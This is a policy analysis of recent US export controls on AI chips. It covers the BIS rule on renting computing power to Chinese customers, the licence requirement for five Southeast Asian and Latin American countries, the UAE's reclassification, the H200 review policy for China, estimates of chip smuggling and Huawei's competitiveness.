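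In the example above, an operator that rents 1,000 H100s to the Shanghai company supplies 15.8 million TPP and so needs a license. If it rents out 500, it supplies 7.9 million and does not need one under § 744.24. It is less clear how to treat ten Chinese customers who rent 100 chips each. The Bureau of Industry and Security's preamble refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. A cautious operator would add the ten rentals together.

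An operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a rental between linked data centers. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers count together if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites that each provide 400 H100s would exceed the threshold, with a combined 12.64 million TPP, only if they were linked. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves D:5 and Macau customers from the rest.

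**Later changes of use.** Suppose the operator bought its chips in good faith for a Japanese customer, but a Chinese customer later takes over the contract. Under the EAR, a change of end use within a country can count as a transfer even if the chips stay put, so the operator has to get a license before the new service exceeds the threshold. This applies even to an owner who had no part in the original sale. Without this rule, a data center could avoid the license requirement by signing its Chinese customers after the chips arrived.

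A supplier also cannot rely on the *de minimis* rules, which ordinarily exclude some foreign-made products from the EAR if their controlled US content is small. A covered US chip remains subject to § 744.24 even when it is built into a foreign server.

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social network plays next. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exclusion covers a large commercial use of rented chips, but the same chips can also train language models. A cloud provider that relies on the exclusion therefore needs some way of knowing what its customers are running, which customers generally prefer to keep private.

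Case-by-case review of rentals is more lenient than BIS's general policy on sales of the most powerful chips to companies from D:5 countries, under which it presumes denial. BIS may see an advantage in rental because an operator can cut off a customer, while a seller cannot easily recover a chip. BIS was free to treat rentals and sales differently, but the text still allows it to refuse nearly every rental application.

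A data center that was already supplying more than the threshold when BIS published the rule on November 19, 2026, has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if it wants to continue. A new service gets no grace period. An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions", which could mean losing access to new American chips.

### Disputes over the rental rule

BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries. It also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying they had never seen another agency write a BIS rule.

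The sharpest legal dispute is over whether deployments made before the new control were lawful. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the control a "logical extension" of the existing one in the preamble. Morrison Foerster discusses BIS's account of earlier deployments in more detail and calls its assertions about their legal status "significant but contestable". This matters to an operator that spent 2025 filling a data center for a Chinese customer. If the arrangement was lawful at the time, the operator only has to decide whether to apply for a license now, but if it wasn't, the operator and its suppliers could face penalties.

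Wiley argues that US export controls did not bar such remote access before the new rule, and the 2009 and 2014 opinions support this. The best argument for BIS may rest on the word "for" in its May 2026 guidance, which required a license when chips were "for" companies from D:5 countries or Macau. A data center built to a Chinese customer's order arguably holds chips "for" that customer, whoever owns them. That reading is plausible for a site whose single tenant chose the hardware, but it is a stretch for a general cloud service with some Chinese customers. If BIS had always read its rules that way, it would have had little need for § 744.24.

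Operators also complain that ownership is hard to trace in practice. Under the rule, they are expected to investigate direct and indirect ownership and control of their customers, but a customer's ultimate parent may sit behind several holding companies in places that publish little about ownership. The threshold partly solves this, because anyone renting 760 H100s for a year is signing a contract worth millions of dollars, and a seller can reasonably ask such a customer who owns it. An operator that has to add up rentals by many small customers, some of them resellers, has a much harder job.

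Supporters of tighter controls can object that the threshold leaves too much computing power uncontrolled. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which match the H100 in the calculations that matter here. A company with 759 such chips could train that model in about five months without crossing the threshold. It could also rent a similar number from each of several unconnected operators. Spreading one training run over distant sites is difficult because the chips must constantly exchange results, but a company can easily divide the work of answering users' questions among sites. The threshold therefore hinders training the largest models more than it hinders running existing ones.

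On November 17, the day after BIS released the text, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### The effect on Chinese AI companies

By early December 2026 there was almost no direct evidence of the rule's effect, because it was about two weeks old and existing services still had more than two months to get a license. Under § 744.24, Chinese labs can still rent computing power below the threshold, and their suppliers can apply for licenses to provide more. How much computing power the labs lose will therefore depend largely on how BIS decides those applications.

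## Whether the list should be longer or shorter

In January 2026 BIS loosened the chip rules for China, and in July it loosened them for selected buyers in the United Arab Emirates. In November it tightened them for five countries that had never been in Country Group D. None of these changes added a country to D:5 or removed one.

### Five more countries

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, it went back to requiring licenses for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it said present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS therefore no longer has to rely on country groups to cover the places it is worried about. It could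 not have used one for these five, since Singapore and Brazil are in Group A with the favored partners.

The case for a longer list is that chips are small and valuable, and a buyer who can't get them in a listed country can look for them in any country left off. Advocates of wider controls can say that BIS has spent four years following the trade from China to Macau, then to the D groups and now to Southeast Asia, and that it will have to keep doing so unless the requirement is worldwide.

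The November rule exempts from its license requirement chips going to companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. Morrison Foerster notes that the seller has to report exempt sales. The exemption is reasonable if BIS trusts American companies to know their customers, but it also gives them a commercial advantage unrelated to diversion.

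BIS has not published the evidence behind its choice of countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule contains no country-by-country account and no estimate of how much licensing would add to what better enforcement could achieve. The five countries also had no chance to respond beforehand. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS used its authority under a 2018 law to skip advance notice and comment. The rule is already in force, and comments on it are open until January 19, 2027.

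Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with the US rules, then asked Washington for the names of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. He said Malaysia lacked the records to enforce the rules, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). His complaint is fair, and it supports licensing, because applications would give BIS much of the information he wants, although BIS might not share it.

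In The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepts a US condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, but rejects any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He was describing negotiations over chips leaving Malaysian factories, whereas the new license requirement mainly affects chips entering Malaysian data centers. Still, the United States needs Malaysian officials to inspect sites and trace shipments, and they may be slower to do so if they feel their country has been singled out.

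Senator Tom Cotton (2025), a supporter of tight controls, had suggested another approach a year earlier. He called Malaysia a "high-risk transshipment point" but credited its officials with starting a crackdown. He asked Commerce to help them screen the owners of new data centers and to work with industry on technical safeguards in the chips sent there, but he did not ask for a license requirement. BIS could require licenses and also cooperate with Malaysia in these ways. Under its rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and a lower standing in the export-control system.

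### The United Arab Emirates moves up

Until July 2026 the UAE was in D:4, so AI chips going there needed a license. BIS then moved it from D:3 and D:4 to A:5, the column for close allies. Either leaving D:4 or joining A:5 would have ended the chip license requirement under the rules BIS was then enforcing, but BIS kept one for the UAE by name, as set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

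The improvement for chips was limited to approved buyers:

- UAE government agencies, though not government-owned corporations
- two Emirati AI companies, which have to become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply to keep their status
- listed American AI companies and their subsidiaries

Entities on the list can receive advanced chips without a license, unless a separate end-use or end-user control applies. An Emirati bank that is not on the list still needs a license. BIS also intends to look favorably on applications involving MGX, a company headquartered in the UAE.

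BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's military cooperation, its investment in the United States and its own export controls, which a BIS officer stationed in the country helps to monitor. It acknowledged that the UAE is a logistics hub that smugglers might use. Singapore is also a hub, and four months later BIS moved it in the opposite direction. There may be good reasons for the difference, but BIS has not published a common test for both countries. The UAE rule does show that country groups are too coarse for controlling chips. BIS wanted to reward an ally with easier access to drones and satellites without opening the ally's whole market to AI processors, so it had to write an exception to its own table.

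### Softer review for China

The January 2026 rule was the main step toward softer controls. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China and Macau. In December 2025, President Trump had announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* connects the rule to a 25% tariff on chips that enter the United States before going to customers abroad.

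To qualify, a chip needs a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits, with the same TPP as the H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900, and Nvidia's B200 is far over the limit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also capped the total computing power of each chip model sent to China and Macau at 50% of what the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the model's launch. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s at home, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The seller must also certify that the sales will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

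Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory has to test samples from it. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the deal. The seller also has to describe the buyer's security, show how the buyer will keep out military users, and list certain foreign customers who will use the chips remotely.

This more lenient policy applies only to exports from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) confirms that reexports, exports from abroad and transfers within China still face a presumption of denial. To qualify, a chip made in Taiwan therefore has to go to the United States, where it can be tested and taxed, before it is exported to China.

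In its January rule, BIS kept the presumption of denial for applications to supply H200s to everyone else in D:5 and to D:5 companies operating elsewhere.

| Buyer and route | Review policy |
|---|---|
| Shanghai company, shipped from the United States | Case by case, if the conditions are met |
| Same company, shipped directly from Taiwan | Presumption of denial |
| The company's subsidiary in Singapore | Presumption of denial |
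| Company in Haiti, shipped from the United States | Presumption of denial |

The third row makes some sense, because BIS may find it harder to check what a Chinese subsidiary does in a third country. The fourth row is hard to defend, because BIS now treats license applications for Chinese buyers more favorably than those for Haitian buyers.

Opponents of the January rule argue that the H200 is too useful to sell to China even though it is a generation old. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented chip clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of the H200's generation. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. Actual sales could be lower, depending on what BIS approves and what Beijing lets its companies buy.

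### Whether an arms-embargo list suits AI chips

The use of D:5 is easy to criticize because the group includes Haiti and the Central African Republic, where hardly anyone is building large AI models, but not Malaysia, which has a huge data-center industry. D:5 would be a poor starting point if BIS wanted a list of places from which chips are likely to reach the Chinese military.

BIS used a shorter list than D:5 in January. Sellers have to disclose only those remote customers located or headquartered in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. This is close to the State Department's group of seven countries under a blanket policy of denial, with Myanmar left out and Russia and Macau added. BIS gave no reason for choosing these eight, but it evidently did not think it needed to know about remote users in other D:5 countries, such as Eritrea.

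Defenders of D:5 can reply that a standing list is simple, because exporters already check it for other purposes, and that it updates automatically when the State Department changes its arms embargoes. Those updates follow arms policy, however, so they added Nicaragua but would not have added Malaysia unless the United States had stopped selling it weapons.

The claim that a broad list blocks rerouting is weaker. A Chinese company barred from buying at home might use a front in another country, but it would have little reason to choose Haiti when well over a hundred countries are outside D:5. A better defense is that including Haiti does very little harm, because almost nobody there is trying to buy the chips and BIS can still approve an application from a university or hospital. Including countries like Haiti is untidy, but it mattered far less than omitting countries like Malaysia.

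Bills in Congress have defined the countries they cover both by reference to Country Group D:5 and by name. The GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers first, based its definition of a "country of concern" on D:5. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its annual defense bill, but Congress left it out of the final law. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a House bill that would let Congress block chip sales much as it can block arms sales, names its countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Congress would have to pass another law to change that list, whereas a reference to D:5 in effect lets the State Department change which countries a law covers whenever it imposes or lifts an embargo.

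### How many chips reach China through other countries

The argument for adding countries depends on how much diversion there is. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

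Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. It first added up chips that prosecutors or journalists said had gone missing or been diverted, then adjusted the total for false or exaggerated allegations, chips that never arrived and undiscovered cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. It then estimated the number of sellers on China's gray market and how much each sold, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate gives more weight to the first method.

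Both methods rely on guesswork, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The most important guess is the share of diversion that comes to light. Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%. It chose the median partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody knows whether chip smuggling is easier or harder to detect than tax evasion.

The known cases come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for about nine-tenths of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, though the indictment traces only $510 million worth of servers to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but Epoch AI considers it possible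 that none did. In a much smaller case, a plea deal supports the figure of 1,776 H100s reaching China through the company Hao Global.

An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000. Their agreement is limited evidence that either figure is right, because Epoch AI borrowed much of its gray-market model from CNAS. A third estimate, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, also started from the CNAS figure.

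These totals don't show which countries the chips passed through, but trade statistics provide a little evidence about Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI says only that the pattern is "consistent with" smuggling. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods travelling through a third port, and not every server contains a controlled chip.

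This is decent evidence for requiring licenses in Malaysia, and the Megaspeed case is a reason to look closely at Singapore. BIS has published nothing comparable for Brazil. It may have intelligence it cannot release, but outsiders cannot judge whether Brazil belongs with the other four.

Supporters of softer controls can use the same figures. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025, and attributes the increase partly to tighter controls, which made smuggled chips more valuable. Legal sales of H200s might replace some of that smuggling. They would do less to reduce smuggling of the newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, which were the most sought-after on China's gray market in 2025 and remain over the January rule's limit. A million legal H200s would also be about one and a half times Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled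 by the end of 2025, so legal sales could add more to China's supply than they remove by reducing smuggling.

### Whether denial helps Huawei

Nvidia has long argued that if American companies can't sell to China, Chinese developers will switch to Huawei, whose Ascend processors are the main domestic alternative. Huawei would then have the revenue and the software developers to become a serious competitor outside China.

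So far Huawei is far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. In November, Epoch compared Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and found that Horinger had about 7% of the capacity. Two sites can't represent two national industries, but the production estimate also shows a large gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even under what it calls very aggressive assumptions about how many chips Huawei can make.

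SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about Chinese production. It calculates that SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, could make tens of millions of Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them, and expects China to be able to support large domestic demand. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which US rules restrict too. Epoch AI thinks that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. That forecast could change quickly if Chinese companies learn to make enough memory of their own.

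Huawei's weakness does not by itself prove that denying China Nvidia's chips works. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes SMIC's difficulties to controls on chipmaking equipment, and those controls would still hold Huawei back if Nvidia could sell freely. Chip controls stop China from making up the shortage with imports. On Epoch AI's figures, about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the United States. Chinese companies would surely have bought more if they could, though nobody can say how much better their models would be.

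Huawei's chips are replacing some of Nvidia's, at least for running models for users. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. This does not show that Huawei can replace Nvidia for training the largest models, which is harder. But every service that moves to Ascend gives Chinese engineers practice with Huawei's software, which is what Nvidia says it fears.

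Looser American rules probably would not stop China's switch to domestic chips. In July 2025, the United States lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, and China then restricted imports of it. Beijing apparently wants its companies to use domestic chips whether or not Washington allows them to buy American ones. Sales of H200s could slow the switch to Huawei, but only as far as the Chinese government permits them.

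### What the controls cost American companies

Nvidia's clearest figure for the cost comes from the H20. After the US government required a license for the chip in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in that quarter for unsold inventory and purchase commitments. It also said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s. The loss was large because China was a large market for the chip. Epoch AI estimates that it imported almost $18 billion worth before the restriction.

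Critics answer that losing a Chinese sale doesn't always reduce Nvidia's revenue, because when chips are scarce Nvidia can sell to someone else. A Chinese order also takes up factory capacity that could have served an American customer. This argument is strongest for chips that can share production lines with newer ones, and weakest for products like the H20, which Nvidia had already made for China. BIS seems to have taken the concern seriously, since it required H200 sellers to certify that American buyers would not have to wait.

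The application itself can also be expensive. BIS's standard estimate for completing the form is about half an hour, but ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns that sellers will incur costs just to collect the required information. Sellers also take on legal risk because they must certify facts about their customers' security and remote users that they can't easily check. BIS expected only about 100 more applications a year under the January rule, so the burden falls mainly on a few large sellers and their Chinese customers.

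Nearly all of these costs come from China being on the list. Removing Haiti, Eritrea and the Central African Republic would save Nvidia almost nothing. Adding Malaysia and Singapore could cost it more through delays and canceled projects, although American cloud companies can still buy chips for their data centers there without a license.
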